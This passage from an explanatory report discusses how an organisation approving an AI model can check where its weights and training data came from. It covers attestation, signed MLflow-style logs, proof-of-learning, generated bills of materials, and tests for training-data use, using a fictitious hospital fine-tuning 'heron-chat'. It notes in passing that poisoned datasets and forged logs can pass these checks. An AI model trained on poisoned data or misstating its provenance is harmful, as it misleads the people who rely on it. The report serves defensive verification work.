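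No method removes the need to trust the inputs. Training on a poisoned dataset can still produce a valid proof or certificate, just as it can pass an exact replay. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* about trusted computers that fetch information from the web. These computers can confirm that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that the report is correct.

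Cesarano and Monperrus propose reducing how much of the process depends on an attestor. Preparing the data, converting file formats and quantizing can produce the same bytes each time, so other people can repeat those steps and compare digests. Only the training step would then need an attestation. An approver could start now, because this requires no new cryptography. Developers would only need to publish their inputs and settings.

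### Checkpoints whose developers kept no such records

Most published models have none of this evidence, and nobody can create it afterwards. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a training record, unlike a software build log, can't be regenerated, because repeating the run would give a different model. If the developer didn't record which data and code it used, that information may be lost for good.

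Many developers keep ordinary logs in programs such as MLflow or Weights & Biases, which track the settings, datasets and results of each run. A developer could now sign these logs along with a digest of the released weights. This would make the developer accountable for the logs, though it could have edited them before signing. If it also kept intermediate checkpoints and the exact data order, a verifier could rerun a few segments of training and check whether the results are close to the saved weights. This is a form of proof-of-learning and has the same vulnerability to forged logs.

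An approver should be careful with documents that software generates after training. ALOHA, a tool described by Vandendriessche and colleagues, produces a bill of materials for a Hugging Face model from the information the model's publisher uploaded. This is useful for keeping an inventory, but it repeats the publisher's claims in a more official-looking format.

A model's weights contain some evidence of its training data. Language models tend to fit recently seen text unusually well, and even a finished model retains faint traces of the order in which it saw its data. Researchers have used these effects to test whether a developer's stated dataset is plausible. Such tests can support a claim that certain text was used, but they can't establish that nothing else was. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, a method of this type could not reliably detect added data. Tests for a single document are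 even weaker. Akgül and colleagues cite research showing that these tests can't confidently confirm or rule out the document's use, especially in large models. Casper and colleagues list provenance and forensics among the open technical problems for open-weight models.

An approver can still begin keeping records when it receives the model. Suppose the hospital has no evidence about how the fictitious heron-chat was trained but wants to fine-tune it on its own letters. Its approval can state that the only evidence for the origin of the weights, 4be1…09d7, is the publisher's word. The hospital can then record those weights as the starting point and run the fine-tuning on a platform that signs its records, or with a recorder like Liu and Sharma's. If the new model later behaves badly, investigators will be able to check the hospital's fine-tuning, though not the training that came before it.
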